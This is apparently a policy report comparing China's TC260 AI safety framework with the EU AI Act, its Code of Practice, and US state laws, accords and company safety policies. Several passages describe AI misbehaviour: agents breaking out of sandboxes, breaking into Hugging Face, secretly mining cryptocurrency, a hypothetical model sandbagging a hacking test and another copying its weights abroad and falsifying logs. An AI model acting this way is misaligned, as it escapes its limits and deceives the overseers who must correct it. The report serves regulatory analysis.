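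A mistake in the spring of 2026 may have encouraged the talks. Wang Zhiyuan retells a CNN report that an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly said the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and realised it was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the case to the talks. Wang infers a link because CNN published the story two days before the talks began in September. The timing is suggestive, but such talks usually take longer than two days to prepare.

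The AI in this case stayed under human control, and people were involved at every step, but most of them believed a false report. The case therefore bears directly on what Xi and Trump reportedly agreed in Shenzhen. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Bessent's own accounts also differ, with one covering "any military decisions" and another only "major" operations, which would leave out a great many decisions.

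Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under pressure may come to rely on AI recommendations. An army that values speed has a reason to shorten human review. If China is serious about human control, the sacrifice will be especially large in the military, and the Framework's advice to companies does not establish whether China will make it.

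Both governments have at least kept some of their other disputes from disrupting the dialogue. The American trade representative kept chip export controls off the agenda. On 8 September American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation (training a model on the answers of someone else's model), and China still took part in the talks that month. Using a trade channel gives the dialogue access to senior leaders, but it also leaves a technical subject to economic officials, while the CAC has the experience of examining models.

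### What Chinese developers have promised

In December 2024 seventeen companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu (now called Z.ai). The English list also includes "DeepQuest", almost certainly a literal translation of DeepSeek's Chinese name. The alliance describes the commitments as industry self-regulation.

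The signatories promised to appoint a leader for AI safety, set up teams to assess risks, and have experts attack each model in tests before it is released or updated. They also promised to protect their data and infrastructure, disclose how they govern safety, and research frontier risks. Under the first commitment, they should define "realistic safety risk baselines" and take appropriate measures for open-source releases. A baseline could in principle stop a dangerous release, but each company sets its own, and "realistic" can be interpreted loosely.

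The commitments focus much more on reliability than on catastrophe. Under them, companies should prioritize testing large models' general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and their performance in fields such as education, healthcare and law. Loss of control appears only in the last commitment, on research, which mentions "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. The signatories did not promise to test for weapons knowledge or to stop at any level of ability. Moonshot, whose model later bypassed the British sandbox, was not among the first signatories.

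### What outsiders can see

The promise of disclosure is the easiest one to check. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, looked for published safety policies from eight developers and compared them with the measures in the European Union's code of practice for advanced models. These cover matters such as how a company identifies risks, who can stop a release, and whether anyone audits the process. All five American companies had published a safety framework, but the institute found none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

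| Developer | First signatory in December 2024 | Public safety framework found in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes | None, for Alibaba Cloud |
| DeepSeek | Yes, as "DeepQuest" in the English list | None |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu | None |
| Moonshot | No | Not in the comparison |

This is a poor result a year after the companies promised to be open about safety governance. They have not quite broken that promise, because a company could claim to meet it with a few paragraphs in a model's documentation. The comparison also favours companies that write long Western-style policies and gives Chinese developers no credit for reporting privately to the CAC.

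A search of public documents can miss much of a company's safety work. Z.ai has no public framework, but according to the same Future of Life Institute comparison, it has 20 to 30 technical staff on safety. It also has a written policy to notify the competent authority promptly if tests show that a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk. On this point Z.ai was stricter than OpenAI, where the institute found no written requirement to notify any outside body in that case.

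Z.ai prefers not to disclose the mission and scope of its safety teams, so outsiders cannot tell whether those teams work on deception and weapons knowledge or mostly on political content. One of the teams does post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, and much of that work is ordinary product development. Outsiders also do not know how high the company's threshold is. If it is very high, the duty to notify the authorities may never apply.

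Anyone can read a published policy and complain if the company breaks it, but the policy does not show what happens in the laboratory. OpenAI had a detailed public framework when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Publication is therefore better evidence of accountability than of safety. Reporting privately makes a company somewhat accountable to the Chinese state, but not to a foreign hospital whose network a Chinese model might attack.

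Outside testing can reveal more than either. The British institute ran Kimi K3 and found that the model could bypass its sandbox, without needing Moonshot's policies or cooperation. Open weights make such tests easier, which is an advantage of the Chinese approach. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' questions about the incident, so it is harder to find out what the company changed afterwards.

### Concordia AI's monitoring of frontier models

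Concordia AI also monitors AI models for frontier risks. At the Shanghai conference it presented its latest report, which covers 47 leading models from around the world. HK01 reports that Concordia has seen four new safety challenges in these models since the start of 2026.

Models can now find software vulnerabilities by themselves and may go on to launch attacks. AI has begun to improve itself recursively, which could lead to unexpected behaviour. Agents are spreading AI into the software of banks, hospitals and factories, so a fault there can do more damage. AI can also run through a cycle of hypothesis, experiment and analysis in days instead of years, which leaves people much less time to review each step.

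These findings cover the models as a group, so they do not show whether Chinese developers are more careful than American ones. They also mix capabilities that testers can measure, such as finding a vulnerability, with forecasts, such as unexpected results of self-improvement. Two months later, TC260 used much the same terms to describe self-improvement and cyberattacks that no one ordered. Concordia may have influenced the drafters, or both may have read the same incident reports.

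Yang Xiaofang, a safety expert for agents at Alibaba, told the conference that companies used to manage a model's fixed skills but now have to manage agents whose behaviour keeps changing. She recommended that they analyse what agents actually do and build controls into every stage of a project. HK01 mentions incidents of the kind she would want to catch, in which agents changed system permissions at night, secretly used a company's servers to mine cryptocurrency, or emptied the inbox of a head of safety.

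Concordia recommends building safety mechanisms into the development process, and its finding about the speed of research is a good reason to do so. If a laboratory's research cycle takes only days, its engineers could have developed several newer versions by the end of the 30 days an ethics committee may take to approve the one they submitted.

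## Comparison with the European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act, a European Union law, regulates several of the risks in TC260's Framework. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers of the most advanced models can comply. Independent experts wrote its safety chapter for the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission published the Code in July 2025, two months before TC260 released Framework 2.0.

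### Risk classes and powerful models

The Act's main classes depend on what an AI system does and where people use it. The Act bans a few practices outright, and since 2 December 2026 the ban has covered systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, will have to meet safety requirements. Chatbots must identify themselves as machines, and deepfakes must carry a label. Most other systems face few or no requirements.

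The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models because one model can end up in thousands of products. Article 53 requires developers of these models to keep technical documentation, give information about the models to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

*Article 55* of the AI Act, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, adds four duties for developers of models "with systemic risk". They must evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks. A risk is systemic if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products built on them. The impact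 may come from the model's reach or from harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. This is broader than catastrophic risk, since large-scale discrimination could qualify even if no one were physically injured.

According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. TC260's 2024 call to register powerful systems included no such figure.

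The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the stricter duties also apply to open-source models, so developers cannot avoid them by publishing a model's weights. This matters for Chinese companies, many of which release open models. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission has sent some Chinese companies formal questions under the Act but has not named them.

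### The Code's four specified risks

The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* has ten commitments. Companies that sign it must look for any systemic risk their model may pose, and they must always assess four specified risks.

The first is CBRN risk, which covers attacks that a model helps people carry out and accidents it contributes to. The Code covers both lower barriers for malicious people and greater harm from an attack, so a model that helps a trained biologist make a worse pathogen would count. TC260's 2024 passage on weapons concerns only non-experts, though it also mentions missiles.

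The Code of Practice defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible sources, including self-replication, self-improvement, deception, power-seeking, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and "self-reasoning", which includes a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Evaluators can test for this ability, unlike the self-awareness on TC260's 2024 list.

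Cyber offence covers large, sophisticated attacks, such as those in which a model automatically finds vulnerabilities and writes the code to exploit them. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It overlaps with TC260's "cognitive warfare", but the Code aims to protect democratic processes and fundamental rights, while TC260's framework aims to protect sovereignty and social order. A government campaign to influence its own citizens therefore fits the European description more easily than the Chinese one.

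### Acceptable risk and the decision to release

Before a model goes on the EU market, a signatory has to identify the model's risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable, as CSET explains.

The decision depends on "systemic risk tiers", which the company defines itself. For each of the four specified risks, the tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's abilities, and there must be at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. A company might set one cyber tier at finding known flaws in small programs and a higher one at breaking into a well-defended network without help. The company must say in advance what safeguards each tier requires, and estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far.

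A signatory must also leave a safety margin, because tests may miss some abilities and users may get around the safeguards. It may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as restricting the release, withdrawing the model or recalling it.

The weakness of this system is that each company sets its own limits, and TC260's five risk levels have a similar problem. But European signatories have to justify their limits to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, while the Framework places no such duty on Chinese companies.

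### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the duties began must comply by 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Article 92 lets the Commission demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Article 93 lets it request safeguards if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses such a request risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

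The AI Office still prefers to talk with developers first, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It sent its first formal requests for information in August. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Office sent one set to developers of some of the most advanced models, covering safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate details of their training data.

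The safety questions followed incidents in which AI models had broken out of their test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers should get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission is also building secure environments to test models itself, etailment reports.

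These powers have practical limits. Nobody can recall every downloaded copy of an open model, and the AI Office needs enough experts. When the Code appeared, the people who led the drafting of its safety chapter recommended a safety unit of 100 staff and warned that nobody at the office had the job of following frontier developments. The Commission has since gained a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

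EU lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The delay does not affect the duties concerning the four specified risks, because those apply to models. An AI agent that operates switches in a power grid would probably count as a high-risk system, so the delay would apply to it.

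### The Framework and the European texts point by point

| Point | TC260's Framework | AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None of its own | The Act is binding; the Code is a voluntary way to comply |
| Addressee | Developers, deployers, operators and users of AI, with many tasks for the state | For systemic risk, developers of the most advanced models on the EU market |
| What triggers a duty | Nothing; risk levels guide voluntary measures | Training above 10²⁵ calculations, equivalent abilities, or designation by the Commission |
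| Loss of control | No single definition; examples range from refusing instructions to complete escape | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Evaluation before release | Advice since 2024 to test regularly and write detailed reports | A full risk assessment, always including the four specified risks |
| Reporting | Advice since 2024 to report safety incidents promptly | A report on each model by its launch; first reports on serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
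| Outside review | A member of a drafting institute recommends third-party checks and official spot checks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission can also evaluate models |
| Penalties | None | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two systems are written for very different audiences. The safety chapter's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it and warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. They could ask a lot of these companies, such as giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days for most tests. TC260 wrote for everyone from laboratories to people using chatbots, so much of its advice has to be simpler.

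The broader scope also has advantages. A furniture maker that uses an AI purchasing agent will find useful advice in Appendix 2 of Framework 3.0. The Code offers the company little help because it covers powerful models, not the systems other companies build with them. The Act's other classes may not cover the agent either.

The European threshold is clearer, since a developer can calculate how much computing power it used. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. An efficient developer might produce a dangerous model below the threshold, and the Commission would then have to notice and designate it. TC260's grading directly includes the system's degree of intelligence, which is better in principle but hard to apply without an agreed measure.

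The definition of loss of control affects what a company looks for. TC260 gives examples instead of a definition. Its 2026 examples are quite good and include some of the behaviour on the European list. The European definition makes it easier to deal with unlisted behaviour. If a model found a new way to avoid correction, an evaluator could still ask whether people were able to direct, modify and shut it down.

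The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A company whose model contributes to an incident must send a first report within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The five-day deadline also applies if a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. China's ethics review measures set no such deadlines for reporting a changed risk.

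The Code also requires at least one senior executive to monitor systemic risk without being in charge of research or products, so that the person judging a launch's dangers does not also profit from it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of this commitment, includes a checklist for assigning responsibilities. TC260's guidelines divide tasks by stage of development and use, which leaves a company free to let the manager in charge of research or products also monitor risk.

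Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice normally need independent evaluators to assess a model before its release. But they choose the evaluators themselves, and may proceed without any if an early search finds nobody qualified, provided they allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, they must give some outside researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. China relies on security assessments and outside testing, and has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, according to Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

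Open models create a gap in the European system. Under the Code, a company doesn't have to protect a model against theft if a more capable one is already free to download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief could download the better model instead. But the exemption also covers the isolated environments that stop a model from copying itself out of the laboratory. As Chinese companies release stronger open models, more closed models could become exempt from both requirements. Their developers would still have to address loss of control under their other commitments.

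### A model that hides its abilities

Suppose a laboratory's new model does badly on a test of hacking skills. An engineer then disguises the same tasks as ordinary customer requests, and the model solves most of them. Six weeks before the launch, records of the model's reasoning show that it recognised the first test and deliberately did badly.

If the company has signed the Code and wants to sell the model in the EU, it cannot rely on the low scores. The Code defines deception to include this behaviour, and evaluators must use the best available techniques to minimise it. They might retrain a copy of the model to cooperate, or give it better tools and more time. New tests could easily take four of the six weeks.

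The company now has to assess the risk of cyber offence because of the hidden skills, and the risk of loss of control because of the concealment. Even if the model turns out to be mediocre at hacking, the company has to consider what else it may be hiding. The company must allow for that uncertainty in its safety margin and involve independent evaluators. If it cannot show that both risks are acceptable, it must not launch the model and must take measures before continuing development.

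The company does not need the Commission's approval, though. It must give the AI Office a report by launch that explains its decision and how it tested the model, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit an interim report first and the full version up to 15 business days after launch. Officials may then receive the detailed evidence only when customers are already using the model.

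The company's own managers are the first who can stop the launch. The executive who monitors risk can object, but the Code does not give that person a veto. The Commission can hold talks with the company beforehand, because developers must notify it when they know they are building such a model. Its power to block the launch is less certain, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research or development before putting them on the market. The company could therefore dispute a formal request made before the launch. After the launch, the Commission can clearly have the model restricted or withdrawn.

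The concealment would not by itself trigger the deadline for reporting an incident, since it happened in a test and harmed nobody. A company that had not signed the Code would still have to evaluate the model and reduce its risks under Article 55, but it would need to convince the Commission that its own methods were adequate.

In China, Framework 3.0 advises the developer to treat the concealment as an inherent risk and apply the recommended safeguards, but the developer would break no rule by ignoring this advice. If the project is subject to an ethics review, however, its head must report the change in risk, and the review committee, which may consist of colleagues, can suspend or end the project.

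The CAC is in a stronger position than the European Commission before a public launch because it can delay a release by withholding registration. But its tests are mostly questions about content, so a model that hides its hacking skills could pass by giving acceptable answers. The ethics measures also do not require anyone to tell the CAC what the engineer found. European regulators are more likely to receive that evidence, which would justify stopping the launch.

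### Guidance against a statute

A fair objection to the table is that it compares a guidance document with a statute. TC260 cannot impose fines, so the absence of penalties in its Framework does not show whether Chinese regulators take the risks seriously. A reader who saw only the table might also wrongly conclude that Chinese developers can release whatever they like.

It would be fairer to compare the Act with China's binding rules: the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, the 2026 AI ethics review measures, the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law and, once it is in force, the mandatory standard for AI agents. The best match for the Code is probably GB/T 45654-2025, TC260's voluntary standard for generative AI services, rather than the Framework. Both the Code and the standard help a company show a regulator that it has met a binding rule. Article 55 of the Act provides for this use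 of the Code, while the Chinese standard's role comes mainly from the way the CAC registers models.

The Chinese system looks considerably stricter in this comparison because the CAC examines public chatbots before launch and the Commission does not. It is still weaker on extreme harm, because no binding Chinese AI rule requires developers to test for weapons knowledge. Signatories to the European Code must assess CBRN risk, and the Code mentions studies of how much a model improves people's performance as one possible method.

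The two governments also have different industrial interests. Of the Code's signatories that Arab48 names, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are American, and only Mistral is European. Strict rules for frontier models in the EU therefore fall mostly on foreign companies, whereas in China they would fall on domestic companies that the government wants to see catch up. EU lawmakers were more lenient with the high-risk rules, which affect many European businesses, and delayed them by at least a year.

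## Comparison with United States laws, standards and company policies

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. It has voluntary guidance from a standards institute, three state laws for developers of the most powerful models, and those developers' own safety policies. The institute's guidance is the closest match for TC260's Framework, since both are non-binding advice from government bodies.

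### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 to help organisations that build or use AI manage the risks. The framework divides this work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation governs by setting rules and deciding who is responsible, which it does throughout the process. It maps by working out where a system will operate and whom it might harm. It then measures those risks and manages them, starting with the most serious.

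TC260's framework lists risks and attaches measures to each, whereas NIST's describes a process for each organisation to identify its own risks. A hospital buying a diagnostic system could use TC260's list to check whether it had overlooked poisoned data or a weak supplier. NIST's framework would be more useful for deciding who should check for such problems, how often, and who can take the system out of service. Most of TC260's governance measures are tasks for the state, while NIST's framework sets no programme of work for the government.

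NIST's framework covers severe harm only briefly, but it states that where catastrophic risks are present, organisations should safely stop development and deployment until they can manage those risks. This instruction is stronger than anything in Framework 1.0. NIST does not define "catastrophic", so each company has to judge when the instruction applies. NIST's framework also calls for ways to deactivate a system that departs from its intended use, much like the one-click control in Framework 2.0. A July 2024 supplement on generative AI lists twelve risks, including easier access to information about CBRN weapons but not loss of control.

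American lawmakers have given NIST's voluntary guidance some legal weight. Under a Texas AI law in force since January 2026, substantial compliance with NIST's generative AI supplement can form part of a company's defence against penalties. California requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national standards into their safety policies, and the NIST guidance is an obvious candidate. Chinese authorities similarly use recommended standards to judge compliance with statutes, though mostly by administrative habit.

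### Catastrophic risk in three state laws

California enacted the first US law on frontier AI safety, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The state's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment replacing its text in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three states as using "the same core regulatory template".

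The template includes the definition of catastrophic risk. California and New York define it identically, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the definition. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

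- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- acts without meaningful human supervision in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

TC260 sets no numerical thresholds for harm. Its Framework 3.0 mentions catastrophic risks and threats to human survival, but officials have to judge for themselves whether a given danger is large enough. A company's lawyers can work more easily with the American thresholds than with none, though the figures are somewhat arbitrary. New York's original bill set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, and the final law halved the number of victims.

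The law's precise definition of catastrophic risk also excludes some cases. Because the harm has to come from a single incident, a million small frauds by AI agents might not count, even if the victims lost billions in total. The definition also excludes information a model gives out if people can already find it in much the same form from a source other than another such model, so a chatbot that recites textbook chemistry poses no catastrophic risk in the legal sense. TC260's 2025 warning covered even basic weapons knowledge in training data, which is more cautious but gives developers little idea of what data they may keep.

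### Who is covered and what they must do

The three laws apply to "frontier models", which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. This threshold is ten times the European one and includes the computing power used for the developer's later fine-tuning. Most of the demanding duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

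A start-up with a very large model and revenues of $200 million would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model. But California's penalty clause covers only large developers, as does New York's main penalty clause. TC260's advice applies to developers of any size. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, so the thresholds, like the Framework, may change as the technology changes.

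Each large developer must write, publish and follow a safety policy on catastrophic risk. The policy must explain how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. When the developer releases a new model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments. It also sends the state a summary of any assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

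| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety policy and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
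| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

TC260 recommended in 2024 that powerful AI systems be registered. New York has come closest to this, although it registers developers rather than systems. Under the text published by the New York State Senate (2026), a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which names the company's main owners and contacts. A developer that fails to file one faces a fine of $1,000 a day. Illinois's main addition is a required audit, the first that any state has imposed on these developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend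 on the result.

The penalties are modest. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists those in Illinois, which match New York's. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, while the European maximum is at least 3 percent. The risk to a company's reputation may matter more, because the state would have to sue it in public.

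California also protects employees who handle safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. TC260's 2024 proposal for a public complaints channel would be less useful for reporting such dangers, because usually only insiders know what a laboratory has found.

None of the three laws sets a capability level at which a developer must stop training or withhold a model. Each company chooses its own limits, and the state can penalise it for breaking them. A company that commits to strict limits therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. In China, TC260 wrote the Framework's safeguards, so companies cannot weaken them, but compliance is voluntary.

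### When a model escapes quietly

Suppose a model copies itself from a laboratory in California to rented servers abroad. It harms nobody, and the company discovers the copy through its ordinary network records.

The company may have no duty to report this. Under the state laws, the removal of a model's parameters from a laboratory or the loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. Another kind of incident requires no injury, but the model must have used deception against its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If the model had falsified the network records to hide the copying, the company would probably have to report the incident.

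The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it. This exception is sensible because testers provoke deception on purpose, and the authorities would otherwise receive too many reports. The July break-in at Hugging Face began in a test of hacking skills, so the exception might not cover it, but a break-in alone might not count as deception of the developer either. TC260's 2026 description of escapes from test environments has no exception for tests. If the company had signed the European Code, it would have five days to report the copying.

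The state laws also leave "loss of control" undefined. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the testing organisation Apollo Research, found no agreed definition in AI research or in other safety-critical industries. They warn that this could lead to false alarms over trivial cases and make real warning signs harder to recognise. They propose sorting cases by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. "Deviation" is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can still end, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, as with human extinction.

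Their scale fits TC260's examples fairly well. A model that disables its shutdown script in a test is at most a deviation, while AI that permanently escapes human control might be a strict case. Under the American threshold of 50 victims, most deviations would not count as catastrophic risks. By contrast, Stix and colleagues report that the definition in a US Senate bill includes any system that acts against its instructions or beyond its intended scope. This definition is closer to TC260's broad use of the term and could include an agent that deletes the wrong file.

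### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, two weeks after China released Framework 3.0, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure the models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and so does an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

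The accord and Framework 3.0 respond to similar behaviour. The accord is better on accountability inside a company, because a board committee can overrule a product manager. TC260 describes what might go wrong in much more detail, and its advice also applies to the many businesses that only use AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does not set a common testing method or appoint a common auditor, so one company's clean audit may mean less than another's.

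A separate federal scheme, under an order that Trump signed on 2 June, lets developers voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The CAC's review of public chatbots, by contrast, is compulsory. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, writes that the Trump administration reportedly finished the US scheme's detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot judge what the reviewers test.

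The US government can act more forcefully. According to the same think tank, in June it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. TC260 treats export controls as a supply chain risk, but in this case the US government used them against an American developer.

### Thresholds in company policies

Under the companies' own policies, if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, the company must have matching safeguards in place, and should pause if it cannot provide them. One threshold might be the ability to help a beginner make a biological weapon, and another might be the ability to break into well-defended networks.

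The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The framework addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the thresholds in the state laws.

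Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. Stix and colleagues note that the company has also committed to assess abilities that could help a model "undermine human control". Anthropic had long made the clearest promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped that promise for cases where it has no significant lead over its competitors.

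Under a threshold policy, a model that could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent needs safeguards even if its developer has not released it. TC260 grades models by setting, intelligence and scale, so it might rate the same model too low while it has no users.

Conversely, a medical chatbot with 100 million users crosses none of the company's thresholds if it is built on a modest model, though a small error in its advice on doses could injure many people. TC260's method would give it a high risk grade because of its setting and scale. A developer would do well to use both approaches, setting thresholds for the model and grading each important product separately.

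### How twelve policies scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, scores the policies that twelve companies published after the 2024 international AI summit in Seoul. It uses 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, that cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process.

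The scores were low, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. A company that combined the best practices from every policy would have scored 51 percent, so companies could improve a good deal by copying their competitors. The largest gap was in governance, where the median was 20 percent and the combined best practices would have scored 75 percent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

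Two of the findings also apply to TC260. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without a measure. TC260's levels of "considerable" and "major" also lack one. Stelling and colleagues call the companies' measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", since the policies mostly describe research still to be done. Chinese officials have likewise named this danger before they know how to prevent it.

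The percentages do not measure safety. The researchers acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from its documents, that they checked whether commitments were present and not how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. Their benchmark comes from earlier work whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote this study. Another team might reasonably weight the criteria differently. The scores are from 2025 and do not reflect Anthropic's later rewrite.

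The study is most convincing on vague language. Many policies use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as a pause in development, which makes it hard to show that a company has violated its policy. This is a serious problem for the state laws, which rely on penalising companies that do not follow their own policies. The study adds that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation in California.

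### Risks that one side lists and the other omits

The differences depend on which American text is compared. The three state laws cover only extreme harm, while NIST's list of generative AI risks is nearly as varied as TC260's.

| Risk | TC260's Framework | Three state laws | NIST's twelve risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI-enabled cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
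| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bias, privacy and false output | Yes | No | Yes |
| Emotional dependence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Environmental costs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lower demand for labour | Yes | No | No |
| Threats to official ideology | Yes | No | No |
| Foreign export controls | Yes | No | No |

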